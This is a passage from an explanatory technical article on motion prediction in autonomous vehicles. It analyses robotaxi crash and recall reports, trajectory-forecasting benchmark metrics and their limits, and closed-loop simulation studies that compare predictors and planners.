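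Shared software also has an advantage, because Waymo could install its fix for the towed pickup in every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving. But Waymo began that update nine days after the collisions and finished it more than three weeks later. A software update could not have protected the second car, which arrived within minutes. Protecting it would have required something faster, such as a warning that sent other cars away from the tow truck's route.

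### Zoox in Las Vegas, April 2025

The Zoox crash resembles the driveway example, but at a higher speed. On 8 April 2025 an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a defect that can arise when a robotaxi is travelling above 40 mph (64 km/h) and a car creeps out of a driveway at right angles to the road and then stops. The robotaxi may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the robotaxi's lane. It may plan its path around that prediction and then be unable to respond in time.

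The software predicted a hazard that didn't appear, and this error was still dangerous, so overestimating danger in a forecast does not always make driving safer. If the software predicts with high confidence that a car will keep going, the planner may, for example, steer towards the space the car should leave behind it. Zoox doesn't say whether this happened.

The word "confident" points to calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, which one crash cannot test.

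Zoox's report is unusually detailed about dates:

| Date in 2025 | What Zoox did |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Paused all driverless driving after the crash |
| 10 April | Concluded from simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and resumed driving in areas with lower top speeds |
| 11 April | Confirmed the root cause, wrote a software update and began testing it |
| 15 April | Completed its safety checks of the update |
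| 16–17 April | Installed the update on all affected vehicles on public roads |
| 1 May | Filed the recall, which covered 270 vehicles |

Zoox repaired its fleet quickly, nine days after the crash. On 10 April, a day before it confirmed the root cause, it decided that slower roads were safe. Engineers can use simulation to find the speed below which roads are safe without knowing the cause of a fault, but only for the situations they thought to simulate.

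Zoox doesn't explain the 40 mph threshold either. The most likely reason is braking distance. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 23 metres from 40 mph. The predictor may well have made the same mistake on slower streets, where the robotaxi still had room to correct it. If so, the threshold only marks the speeds at which the mistake causes a crash.

### How the errors compare

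| Case | Forecast | What happened | Known source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Pedestrian standing still or moving along the next lane | She walked across the road | Discarded history, and no goal of crossing |
| Cruise, 2023 | Bus keeps moving forward | Bus slowed down | Assumption about the hidden front section |
| Waymo, 2023 | Not published | Pickup stayed at an angle across two lanes | Pickup not lined up with the tow truck |
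| Zoox, 2025 | Car enters the lane | Car stopped | Not published beyond "inaccurately confident" |

In all four cases, the system detected the other road user before the crash but wrongly predicted how that road user would move.

The Zoox case was the only one that depended mainly on a driver's intentions, which make motion prediction hard in principle. The unpredictability of other people is a poor explanation for the other three failures, because an attentive person could have made a good forecast from what was visible. The woman kept walking, the back of the bus was slowing, and the pickup followed the tow truck at the same odd angle.

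Frequent updating did not help much either. Uber's system revised its forecast repeatedly over more than four seconds but kept returning to the same two wrong forecasts. Updating corrects random errors, but an error that comes from a built-in assumption usually recurs in the next forecast.

The public accounts mostly do not establish whether these were failures of neural networks. The NTSB says Uber's path prediction had goals for each class and a rule for discarding history, which sounds like hand-written logic, although a network may have supplied the classes. Cruise does not say whether the part that tracked the hidden section was learned or programmed. Waymo marked the "Description of the Cause" field in its towed-pickup report as not reported, and Zoox repeated its description of the defect in the same field of its own report.

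The difference affects the repair because engineers can read a changed rule and work out which situations it affects. A retrained network may behave differently in situations unrelated to the crash, so they need to test it much more widely. The difference also limits what these crashes show about learned predictors. They are evidence that prediction errors can contribute to collisions, but not that networks make more of those errors than rules do.

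### Similar recalls in 2026

The closest parallel from 2026 is a recall by Avride, a developer whose test cars carry a human operator. NHTSA opened an investigation in May, citing 21 incidents. In August, Avride filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) for 223 vehicles. The report describes cars that moved towards or into the next lane without giving way to a vehicle already there. The company attributes this to conditions in which the system "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence".

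The wording resembles Zoox's, but the confidence here applies to the car's own manoeuvre. Avride does not say whether its software predicted the other vehicle's motion wrongly, or predicted it correctly and planned badly. Its remedy restricted what the planner may do, for instance by blocking a lane change when the system identifies a possible conflict. Such restrictions can make a crash less likely without improving the prediction.

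Among the other recalls that year, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerned cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerned software that might not detect heavy smoke. Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo filed two more on the same day in November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control. None of these descriptions identifies a wrong forecast of another road user's path as plainly as the reports from 2023 to 2025 do. Predictors may have improved, or companies may just be describing their faults differently, and a handful of recalls is too few to show which.

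### What a crash refutes and what it leaves open

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Those trips did not prove that the system could cope with whatever happened there, because the design gap exposed by the crash had been present during them too. The gap concerned jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met them while the system was driving.

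A claim about a rate, such as "fewer than one crash per ten million miles", allows for some crashes, so a single crash cannot refute it outright. Testing the claim requires counts of both failures and opportunities to fail, and the crash reports contain very little data on either.

In the Cruise case, the relevant opportunities would be the occasions when an articulated bus hid its own front section and then braked close to the car. Cruise reports one collision and calls the circumstances rare, but does not say how many such occasions there were. Without that number, we cannot tell whether the software failed once in 10,000 occasions or once in two.

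Dividing the two pickup collisions by the more than ten million driverless miles Waymo had driven by February 2024 would not give the predictor's failure rate. The collision count leaves out every wrong forecast that did no harm, and any other crash in which a forecast played an unreported part. It also counts one flaw twice, because both cars failed for the same reason at the same pickup. The miles span many versions of the software.

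Waymo calls the chance of meeting such a combination of vehicles "exceptionally low" but gives no number that an outsider could check. Two collisions within a few minutes do not contradict the claim, because both involved the same tow truck.

### Why a fix must do more than pass the original scene

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its predictor to keep an object's history when the object's classification changed, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. Uber also removed the one-second delay before braking, then simulated the crash with the new software. According to the NTSB, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time.

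This check was necessary but weak. A company is unlikely to release a fix that fails on the scene that prompted it, so a pass is almost no help in distinguishing a fix that works only in that scene from one that works in all similar scenes.

In Uber's replay, the new software classified the woman correctly from 4.5 seconds onwards, so the result gave little evidence of what would happen if the classification kept changing during those seconds, as it had in the real crash. To test that part of the repair, engineers would have to make the classification change repeatedly on purpose.

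Volvo's simulation of its own emergency braking was better designed. Volvo ran 20 versions, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, so small differences in how she walked changed the outcome. If Volvo had run only one version, it would probably have reported simply that the braking avoided the collision. Even so, 17 out of 20 is not the probability of avoiding such a crash, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, and it did not choose the variations according to how often they occur.

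Cruise installed its fix two days after hitting the bus, then investigated for four more days, partly to find out in which circumstances the error could have occurred. The update was therefore on the road before the company had finished working out what the fix needed to cover. Useful variations on the bus crash would have included a lorry with a trailer, a turning bus and a front section that disappeared for longer. For the towed pickup, they might include a boat on a crooked trailer, and for the Zoox crash, a car creeping out of a side street or a parking space.

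Waymo's trouble with freeway construction shows that fixing one form of a problem can leave other forms in place. After its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how well its cars recognised closures. In May its cars entered construction lanes in a different way, by driving between the cones that separated those lanes from the next one. In June the company installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car down inside them.

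In another incident, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which led to a collision or injury.

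These accounts do not establish that the autumn incidents had the same technical cause as those in May, but that makes little difference to a road worker behind the cones. Waymo's cars had a similar problem with stopped school buses, which they kept passing after an update and a recall, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

Rivers reports that at the end of November Waymo still had no final remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways. Zoox had imposed a smaller restriction when it kept its cars off the faster Las Vegas routes for a week. Such restrictions are expensive, but they cover even variants of the problem that nobody has thought of, if the company has drawn the boundary in the right place.

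## Scoring predictions against recorded driving

In benchmarks built from recorded driving, a program scores the predictor on every selected road user in tens of thousands of scenes, whether the forecast was good or bad. Unlike crash reports, these benchmarks therefore count the opportunities to fail as well as the failures, which solves the main problem with chosen pictures. But most of the scores measure the distance between predicted and actual positions, which doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous an error is.

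### From a recorded scene to a score

These benchmarks are open-loop tests, which means that nothing the predictor outputs changes what happens next in the recording. Waymo's benchmark works like this:

1. Cars with sensors record traffic, and software turns the recordings into tracks on a map.
2. As in training, the predictor receives the map and the part of each scene before a reference moment. The organisers keep the rest of each test scene hidden.
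3. For up to eight road users per scene, the predictor outputs six modes, each with a confidence.
4. Researchers submit the forecasts, and a server compares them with the hidden future and returns a score for the leaderboard.

The organisers select the road users "to include interesting behavior and a balance of object types", according to Waymo's *Motion Prediction*. This selection makes the test more demanding than a random sample of traffic, and it means that a predictor's miss rate on the benchmark is not its miss rate on the road.

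### Where the leaderboards stand in 2026

Researchers use Waymo's dataset and Argoverse 2 most. Many also use the older Argoverse 1, which has about 324,000 shorter scenes, each with two seconds of history and three seconds to forecast.

Waymo's leaderboards still accept entries, although Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal competition for 2026. *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (2026) notes that the Argoverse 2 leaderboard has closed. The dataset's makers have also released the futures they had kept hidden. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) uses a copy downloaded in October, and states that the data splits were fixed in advance and that the test scenes were not used to make any decisions. This is good practice, but readers now have to trust that it was followed,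 whereas a server that kept the answers hidden used to enforce much of it.

The same team found that 74% of the 24,984 scenes in the Argoverse 2 test set have a road user going straight and 13% have one turning. Only 463, fewer than 2%, require predicting the path of a cyclist or motorcyclist. A predictor could therefore handle two-wheelers very badly without much effect on its average score.

### The distance measures

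Let dₖ(t) be the distance in metres between the position that mode k gives for time step t and the recorded position at that step. There are T steps and K modes. The joint measures cover A road users at once, and dᵢₖ(t) is the distance for road user i. Yao gives the standard definitions:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error (ADE) | (1/T) Σₜ dₖ(t) | Mean distance along one path |
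| Final displacement error (FDE) | dₖ(T) | Distance at the last step |
| minADE | minₖ (1/T) Σₜ dₖ(t) | ADE of the best of K modes |
| minFDE | minₖ dₖ(T) | FDE of the best of K modes |
| Miss rate | Share of road users with minₖ dₖ(T) > 2 m | How often no mode ends close enough |
| minSADE | minₖ (1/A) Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ dᵢₖ(t) | Mean distance in the best joint future |
| minSFDE | minₖ (1/A) Σᵢ dᵢₖ(T) | Final distance in the best joint future |

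Argoverse 2 uses the two-metre limit. Waymo uses a rectangle aligned with the road user's actual heading, and the rectangle's size depends on the road user's speed.

The best-of-K versions score only the best mode because a driver who might wait or go will do only one of them, and it would be unfair to penalise a predictor for also listing the other. But the program picks that mode using the recorded outcome, which a planner doesn't have when it must act. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026), in *MoCAR*, report that their predictor's best of six modes ends 1.17 metres from the real position on the Argoverse 2 test set, while its most probable mode ends 4.08 metres away. The other leading models have similar gaps. Xu and colleagues tested the confidences only for ranking the modes, and say that their suitability for planning remains untested.

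The joint measures correct another way in which scoring each car separately overstates accuracy. Suppose two cars approach a junction where only one can go first, and a predictor offers two futures, one in which both go and one in which both wait. In reality the first car goes and the second waits. Each car's path matches one of the two futures perfectly, so minFDE is zero, even though neither future happened. If going and waiting end 20 metres apart, each future is right about one car and 20 metres wrong about the other, so minSFDE, which averages the error over both cars, is 10 metres.

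Joint forecasting is much harder for current models than forecasting single road users. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) compares eleven entries on Waymo's 2025 benchmark for interacting road users, and the best has a miss rate of 38%. A model from the same family has a miss rate of 12% on the benchmark for single road users. Some of that difference comes from the scenes, because Waymo selects the interactive ones separately.

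### A cyclist who turns left

A cyclist rides towards a junction at 5 metres per second. The predictor outputs six possible paths. Five go straight on and share 98% of the probability, and the sixth, with 2%, turns left across the self-driving car's path. The cyclist turns left and after six seconds is 10 metres further along the road and 20 metres to the left. The predicted left turn ends 40 centimetres from that point.

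The minFDE is 0.4 metres, about a third of the best models' average on Argoverse 2, and the forecast does not count as a miss. But the most probable mode ends 30 metres straight ahead, 28 metres from the cyclist's actual position. A planner that ignores modes with a probability below 5% would have discarded the accurate one and driven on as if nobody were going to cross.

To account for this, the main ranking measure of Argoverse 2 adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the minFDE, where p is the probability of the closest mode, as *ControlledShifts* (2026) describes. The cyclist forecast scores 0.4 + 0.98², or 1.36. A second predictor that gives the left turn 60% but places its end 1.5 metres off scores 1.5 + 0.4², or 1.66. It ranks worse, although it would have given the planner a far better warning. The penalty can never exceed 1, so giving almost no probability to what happened raises the score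 no more than an extra metre of error does.

None of this proves that the 2% was badly calibrated, because it was exactly right if two in a hundred such cyclists turn left.

### One predictor with two very different scores

Waymo's ranking measure, soft mAP, takes more account of confidence. The program sorts all predictions in the dataset by confidence. In each scene, the most confident path that ends inside the rectangle counts as a hit, further paths inside it are ignored, and paths outside it count as false alarms. The score is high if the hits come near the top of the list. The 2% left turn would be a hit near the bottom, below many false alarms, so it would add little to the score. Waymo also computes the score separately for each type of path, such as straight or left, and averages the results, so rare manoeuvres count as much as common ones.

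Soft mAP and minFDE reward different behaviour, as Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, explain. If a cyclist will probably go straight, a predictor can lower its expected minFDE by placing several modes close together on the straight path, at slightly different speeds. For soft mAP those extra modes are wasted, and it is better to spread them over different outcomes. Knoche and colleagues trained one network to output a full probability distribution and then picked six paths from it in two ways. The network's weights were identical in both rows:

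| Rule for picking six paths | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover as many outcomes as possible | 0.50 | 9.0% | 1.33 m |
| Minimise the expected distance | 0.16 | 12.0% | 1.03 m |

Each row scores better than every rival in the comparison on the measure it was designed for. On soft mAP alone, one would look like a leading predictor and the other like a very poor one. Part of any leaderboard position therefore reflects how well the developers fitted the output to the measure, which does not help a planner that needs something else.

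### What an average leaves out

Averages also hide the situations in which a predictor is weak. Xu and colleagues separated the 3,007 Argoverse 2 validation scenes in which the road user turns by at least 45 degrees from the rest. Their model misses 28% of the scenes with such turns and 12% of the others. An older model, QCNet, misses 36% and 13%. The overall miss rates, 13% for their model and 16% for QCNet, are close to the rates for scenes without such turns because those scenes make up most of the data.

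Rare large errors can also disappear in an average. One predictor might be off by 0.5 metres every time, while another is off by 0.3 metres in 99 cases out of 100 and by 20 metres in the last. Both average about 0.5 metres. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) therefore also counts the errors above a tolerance and reports how far they exceed it. It rightly presents the tolerance as a practical choice rather than a standardised safety boundary, since nobody has established one.

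Two models that score the same on one dataset may score differently on another. On the Argoverse 2 test set, Xu and colleagues' model and another model, DeMo, have the same minFDE, 1.17 metres, and the same miss rate, 13%. Xu and colleagues then ran both on Argoverse 1 without retraining. Their model's miss rate was 11% and DeMo's was 25%, even though the forecasts covered only three seconds. The most likely explanation is that Argoverse 1 provides only two seconds of history. DeMo's miss rate also nearly doubled when Prutsch and colleagues shortened its history. But the datasets differ in other ways, so this is only a guess.

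### One metre towards the car, one metre away

In the driveway example, the dangerous error was much smaller than the harmless one. Two errors of the same size can also differ in danger, because a distance does not include direction. Suppose the ego vehicle, again with 75 centimetres of lane on either side, is about to pass a cyclist on its right. The forecast is that the cyclist's left handlebar will stay 25 centimetres outside the lane, one metre from the car.

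If the cyclist rides one metre further to the right than predicted, the gap is two metres and the car does not touch the cyclist. If the cyclist rides one metre further to the left than predicted, the handlebar is 75 centimetres inside the lane and touches the car if the car holds its course.

In both cases the ADE and FDE are one metre and the forecast does not count as a miss. Any measure that uses only the distance between predicted and recorded positions must score them equally. Some benchmarks also report a collision rate, which *ControlledShifts* defines as the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes too close to another road user's real path. This rate does not distinguish the two cases either, because the forecast is the same in both. A measure can tell the two errors apart only if it takes into account where the ego vehicle is going.

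### FluidTest: asking people whether an error is dangerous

The best recent evidence on how distance relates to danger concerns the ego vehicle's planned path, not forecasts of other road users. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) introduced an evaluation called FluidTest. The researchers kept 151 scenes from Waymo's dataset of long-tail scenes, dropping those with an obviously uncertain future, those in which the human driver held a constant speed, and those with faulty camera data.

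In each scene, annotators compared the planner's path with the human driver's and decided whether the planner's path added a threat, with "not sure" as an option. A chain of AI agents then assigned each threat to one of 32 types, which Sun and colleagues had drawn from California's driver handbook, and checked it against a decision graph. Human reviewers decided the cases the agents left open. The main score is the share of scenes with no added threat.

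| Planner | Mean error over five seconds | Scenes with an added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The planner with the smallest error added threats most often, and the one with the largest error added them least often. Sun and colleagues reimplemented Poutine themselves because its developers had released no code, and VMA is the group's internal planner. The results show that the planner with the smallest error is not necessarily the safest, but a comparison of three planners whose errors lie within 18 centimetres of each other cannot establish that smaller errors make driving worse. For any single planner, larger errors were associated with more threats, especially when the errors were very large or were measured over five seconds instead of three.

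Human ratings did no better. Waymo's dataset includes a Rater Feedback Score, which scores a planner's path out of 10 by comparing it with a few paths that people have rated. Sun and colleagues sorted the scenes into ten bins by this score, and 40% of those in the top bin still contained an added threat. That is only about six scenes out of about 15, but the individual cases are persuasive. In one, the human driver yielded to a cyclist coming from the left, while the planner did not and still scored 10. In another, the human driver did not move for five seconds, while RAP crept into the intersection and also scored 10.

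This matters because developers compete on these numbers. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a rater score of 8.005038 and a five-second error of 2.5969467 metres on Waymo's hidden test scenes, giving the error to a tenth of a micrometre. VMA has almost the same scores, 8.06 and 2.61 metres, and it added a threat in about half of the FluidTest scenes.

The threats were annotators' judgements, though, not crashes. Annotators were instructed to include plausible future risks, and the largest group of threats concerned poor driving quality rather than collisions. The scenes were also deliberately difficult, so the 65% figure does not measure performance in ordinary driving. Five people labelled Poutine's paths. The three who were researchers on the project agreed in 79% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The two outsiders were less consistent,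 but they had not received the same training. Two of the researchers had also been less consistent at first and improved after the group added more examples to the guidance. The agreement therefore shows that people can learn to apply this group's standard of defensive driving, but not that other safety experts would choose the same standard.

### FluidTest's case against simulation scores

Sun and colleagues also argue that simulation scores no longer separate good planners from bad ones. Leading planners now score close to or above the reported human level on common simulation benchmarks. They say a planner can speed up where it should yield, avoid a simulated collision and lose no points. Much of this problem comes from how simulated traffic reacts, or fails to react, to the ego vehicle.

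Sun and colleagues tested five planners on a benchmark called NAVSIM and listed the scenes in which each scored zero. Any two lists overlapped by only 17% to 44%. They conclude that the benchmark mostly picks up quirks of each planner, since all five should fail in hard scenes. This does not quite follow, because planners with different designs may have different weaknesses, and a good test would then produce different lists.

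Sun and colleagues' claim that FluidTest finds more stable hard cases is also weaker than it looks. Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes where RAP did. But by the labels used for this comparison, Poutine added a threat in 80 of all 151 scenes, so chance alone would give an overlap of 53%. When Sun and colleagues took the worst half of the scenes by rater score, the overlap was 70%. The two measures are therefore about equally stable when their lists are of similar length. The strongest argument for FluidTest is that it assesses danger directly.

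### Weighting errors by their effect on the planner

Predictors could be tested in a similar way. Da and colleagues cite researchers who have argued since 2020 that distance errors do not correspond to the safety and comfort of the whole car. The natural remedy is to weight each error by its effect on the planner.

The simplest weight is the planner's sensitivity to the prediction. Engineers move a predicted position slightly, record how much the cost of the planner's best path changes, and multiply the prediction error by that amount. An error in predicting a car that is driving away gets a weight near zero. This weighting removes many harmless errors, but it does not distinguish between the two one-metre errors, because both have the same forecast and therefore the same weight.

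A better method, though it takes more computation, is to run the planner twice, once with the forecast and once with the recorded future, and judge both plans against what really happened. The score is how much worse the forecast made the plan. When the cyclist keeps further right than predicted, both plans hold the lane and the score is about zero. When the cyclist comes left, the plan based on the forecast hits the handlebar and the other slows down or moves over, so the score is very large.

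However, the score then depends on the planner as well as the predictor. A cautious planner that always leaves two metres of clearance would make both errors harmless. Developers have to repeat the scoring when they change the planner, and a public leaderboard would have to choose a single planner, probably one that no company uses. The recorded cyclist also cannot react to the new plan.

Da and colleagues tried a different approach in December 2025, which they call scenario-driven evaluation. They reason that accuracy matters most in simple traffic, while in critical scenes a predictor should cover many possible futures. A small network estimates the probability P that a scene is critical, and the score is

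Score = P × spread − (1 − P) × ADE

where spread is the measure of how widely the modes fan out. In the same simulated drives in which low error had gone with worse driving, the new score correlated positively with good driving for all three predictors, from 0.18 to 0.27. A higher score also went with slightly fewer collisions.

That is an improvement, but a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only 7% of the variation in driving quality. For two of the predictors, spread and low ADE each correlated negatively with good driving, and only their combination correlated positively. The gain must therefore come from P, which describes the scene and not the forecast, so the score may partly reflect differences between scenes rather than between predictors. The score also subtracts metres from square metres, so measuring in feet would change the relative weight of the two terms. Scattering a predictor's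 modes at random could also raise its score in critical scenes. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to places that a road user could physically reach, which would reduce that problem without solving it.

### What open-loop scores are still good for

Open-loop scoring is quick, repeatable and the same for every developer. A developer can run each new version of a predictor on the same 25,000 scenes overnight and check whether it got worse at anything, which isn't possible with road tests.

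Scores on recorded driving also measure prediction errors precisely when there are enough scenes. With a miss rate of 13% on 24,984 independent scenes, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points, so a rise to 15% after an update is real. For the 463 two-wheelers, the margin is about 3 points, and the same rise could be noise. To detect a change that small for cyclists, developers need more recordings of them, and can calculate in advance how many.

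Bad scores are more informative than good ones. A predictor that misses 28% of sharp turns has a problem that engineers should investigate, whatever its average score, and they can find the missed scenes in the benchmark results. A low miss rate shows only that one of the predicted modes usually ended near the right place.

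## Testing the predictor inside a simulated drive

A recorded drive stays the same whatever the predictor outputs. On the road, a forecast changes the ego vehicle's plan, the plan changes what other drivers do, and the predictor then has to forecast behaviour that it helped to cause. Closed-loop tests restore this feedback, usually in a simulator. The system's output moves the ego vehicle, and in the better simulators other road users react to the ego vehicle's movements. These tests measure driving quality more directly than displacement errors do, but the reliability of their results depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

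### How a forecast changes the traffic

A self-driving car is coming down a slip road at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and has to merge onto a motorway. A van in the nearest lane is approaching from behind at 25 metres per second (90 km/h).

A cautious predictor forecasts that the van will hold its speed. The planner brakes, the van drives past, and the forecast is right. A bolder predictor forecasts that the van will slow to let the car in. The planner accelerates and moves over, the van's driver brakes, and this forecast is right too.

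Suppose a dataset contains the same merge, with a human driver who pulled in ahead of the van. The bold forecast is accurate when scored against that recording and the cautious one is wrong, although the cautious one would have come true if the car had been using that predictor. Low error in a closed loop isn't enough either, because a very cautious car could stop at the end of the slip road and correctly predict every vehicle that passes it.

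In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) call the missing feedback the dynamics gap. It is the difference between the traffic in a fixed dataset and the traffic that develops when a particular predictor informs the car's decisions.

### Eight predictors in closed loop

Tran and colleagues tested eight predictors in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense urban traffic on real-world maps. Four were simple methods, such as assuming that everyone keeps a constant velocity, and four were neural networks. The team tested each predictor with two planners. RVO treats the forecast as certain and plans only a short time ahead, while DESPOT accounts for uncertainty and other road users' reactions. The planners controlled only the car's speed, and a separate program steered it along a 50-metre route. Each experiment ran every predictor through 50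 scenarios.

The team trained the predictors on almost 48,000 scenarios recorded in the same simulator and calculated their errors on recordings from that simulator, so differences between real and simulated traffic cannot explain the results. The driving score averaged three quantities: how rarely the car came within a metre of another road user, how fast it travelled and how smoothly it drove.

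Average displacement error on the recordings did not correlate significantly with the driving score. With DESPOT, larger errors went with better driving, but this could be chance because there were only eight predictors. Tran and colleagues then measured the errors during the simulated drives, comparing each forecast with what the road users did in response to that car. These errors tracked driving quality much better. The researchers attribute 77.0% of the original mismatch to the dynamics gap with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT.

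These shares overlap with those of other causes. With RVO, scoring the best of several modes instead of a single path closed 70% of the mismatch by itself, so the two shares add up to 147%. Some of the improvement may also come from measuring the errors and the driving scores on the same drives, since a drive that goes badly may produce traffic that is harder to predict. The experiment is good evidence that feedback matters, but the percentages depend too much on the method to apply to other systems.

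### When a simple rule drives better than a network

In another part of the experiment, the simulator did not wait for slow predictors. DESPOT considers many possible futures before each decision, so a slow predictor leaves it time to consider fewer of them. The scores with DESPOT were:

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Score at real-time speed | Score with 30 times as long to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
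| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (neural) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (neural) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN (neural) | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |

When the planner had to run in real time, the constant-velocity rule clearly beat HiVT. In the thirtieth of a second between decisions, the planner has time for about 30 constant-velocity forecasts but only one from HiVT. The difference almost vanished when the planner had 30 times as long to compute, so computing speed accounts for nearly all of it. Even with the extra time, a rule that assumes constant acceleration scored best.

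These results do not show that developers should go back to such rules. Newer chips are faster, and a planner that needs only one forecast per decision, such as RVO, loses much less time. RVO's results did not change with the time allowed. The delay would matter more for designs like the one Zoox's engineers described, in which the planner queries the predictor about several possible actions.

The experiment was also limited because the traffic was simulated and the predictors received the exact positions of road users instead of the output of imperfect sensors. The safety measure counted closeness as well as collisions, because DESPOT rarely caused collisions. A car that passes a parked van at 90 centimetres loses points even if it is in no danger, so the scores are not crash rates.

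### What later experiments changed

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, repeated the comparison with stronger networks. They used 50 interactive 15-second scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving, and paired every predictor with two planners. One planner uses only the most probable mode. The other, a contingency planner, prepares separate plans for different modes but keeps the first moments of all the plans identical so that it can delay the choice. In the merge, it could keep both options open until it is clear whether the van's driver will brake.

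The "Mini" networks are smaller versions of the originals. The perfect forecast is the recorded motion itself.

| Predictor | Average error of best mode on recordings | Crashes in 50 scenes, single-mode planner | Crashes in 50 scenes, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 6 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 7 | 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 5 | 2 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 6 | 4 |
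| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 8 | 1 |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and slightly larger errors, yet it crashed less often with the contingency planner (once, compared with four times) and had the best overall driving score of any real predictor. The difference in crashes could easily be chance. The planner had a much clearer effect. Across all eight predictors in the study, including the perfect one, switching to the contingency planner reduced crashes from 55 to 19 in 400 drives.

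No improvement in the predictor could have prevented the six crashes that occurred with a perfect forecast and the single-mode planner, so engineers who counted all crashes as prediction failures would have worked on the wrong component.

The two studies had different results on consistency, meaning how little a forecast changes from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues found it only weakly related to driving quality. Bouzidi and colleagues found that it mattered for the single-mode planner, which had to replan whenever the most probable mode changed. If the forecast for the van keeps switching between yielding and not yielding, a planner that uses only the most probable mode will alternately brake and accelerate, while the contingency planner has already prepared for both.

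*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo study, provides evidence in favour of recorded-data scores. It trained a series of similar models of up to 118 million parameters, then adapted them to plan the ego vehicle's path along a route. As training compute increased, both errors on recordings and failures in 30-second simulated drives fell. The study suggests that earlier work found no link between the two because it compared models that differed in many ways at once.

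That explanation is plausible, but it does not account for MTR and MTR-Mini, which share a design. The size of the improvement probably matters too. Waymo varied training computation by a factor of more than 100, while the two MTR models differ by four centimetres of average error. Waymo's definition of failure also makes the two measures more likely to agree. A drive fails if the car makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did, so a model that closely imitates the recorded driver will tend to do well on both.

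More training data also seems to help less after a point. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), driving models trained by imitation had fewer simulated collisions as the training set grew, but the improvement leveled off after about 20,000 scenes.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores for planners. Across seven planners, the rank correlation between distance from the human path and the score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with reactive traffic, was only −0.36 and not statistically significant. NAVSIM replays recorded traffic but checks the planned path for collisions, lane departures and progress. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive scores across eight planners. Checks for particular kinds of bad driving therefore seem to capture much of the information about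 closed-loop performance that distance misses, at least for planners.

### Training with the feedback included

If a predictor does badly in situations that its own output creates, developers can include those situations in its training. Yadav and Meisen did this with their network for predicting the ego vehicle's path, the one whose collision rate rose when it made new predictions more often. During training, the simulated car follows the network's path for two seconds and usually ends up slightly off the recorded route. The network then predicts again from there, and training corrects the new prediction towards the recorded path. The network thus learns to recover from its own errors, which ordinary training does not include.

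The table gives the share of six-second drives that ended in a collision when the network made a new prediction every second.

| Test data | Ordinary training | Closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.74% | 2.00% |
| Frankfurt intersection | 10.13% | 2.08% |

The improvement at the busy intersection is large, and the car stayed as close to the recorded route as before. But the car still collided in one of every 50 six-second drives, or about once every five minutes of driving. The tests had no separate planner or collision checker, so this is not the crash rate of a complete system. The network tested also predicts the car's own path, and training one to predict other road users in this way would require simulated road users that react realistically.

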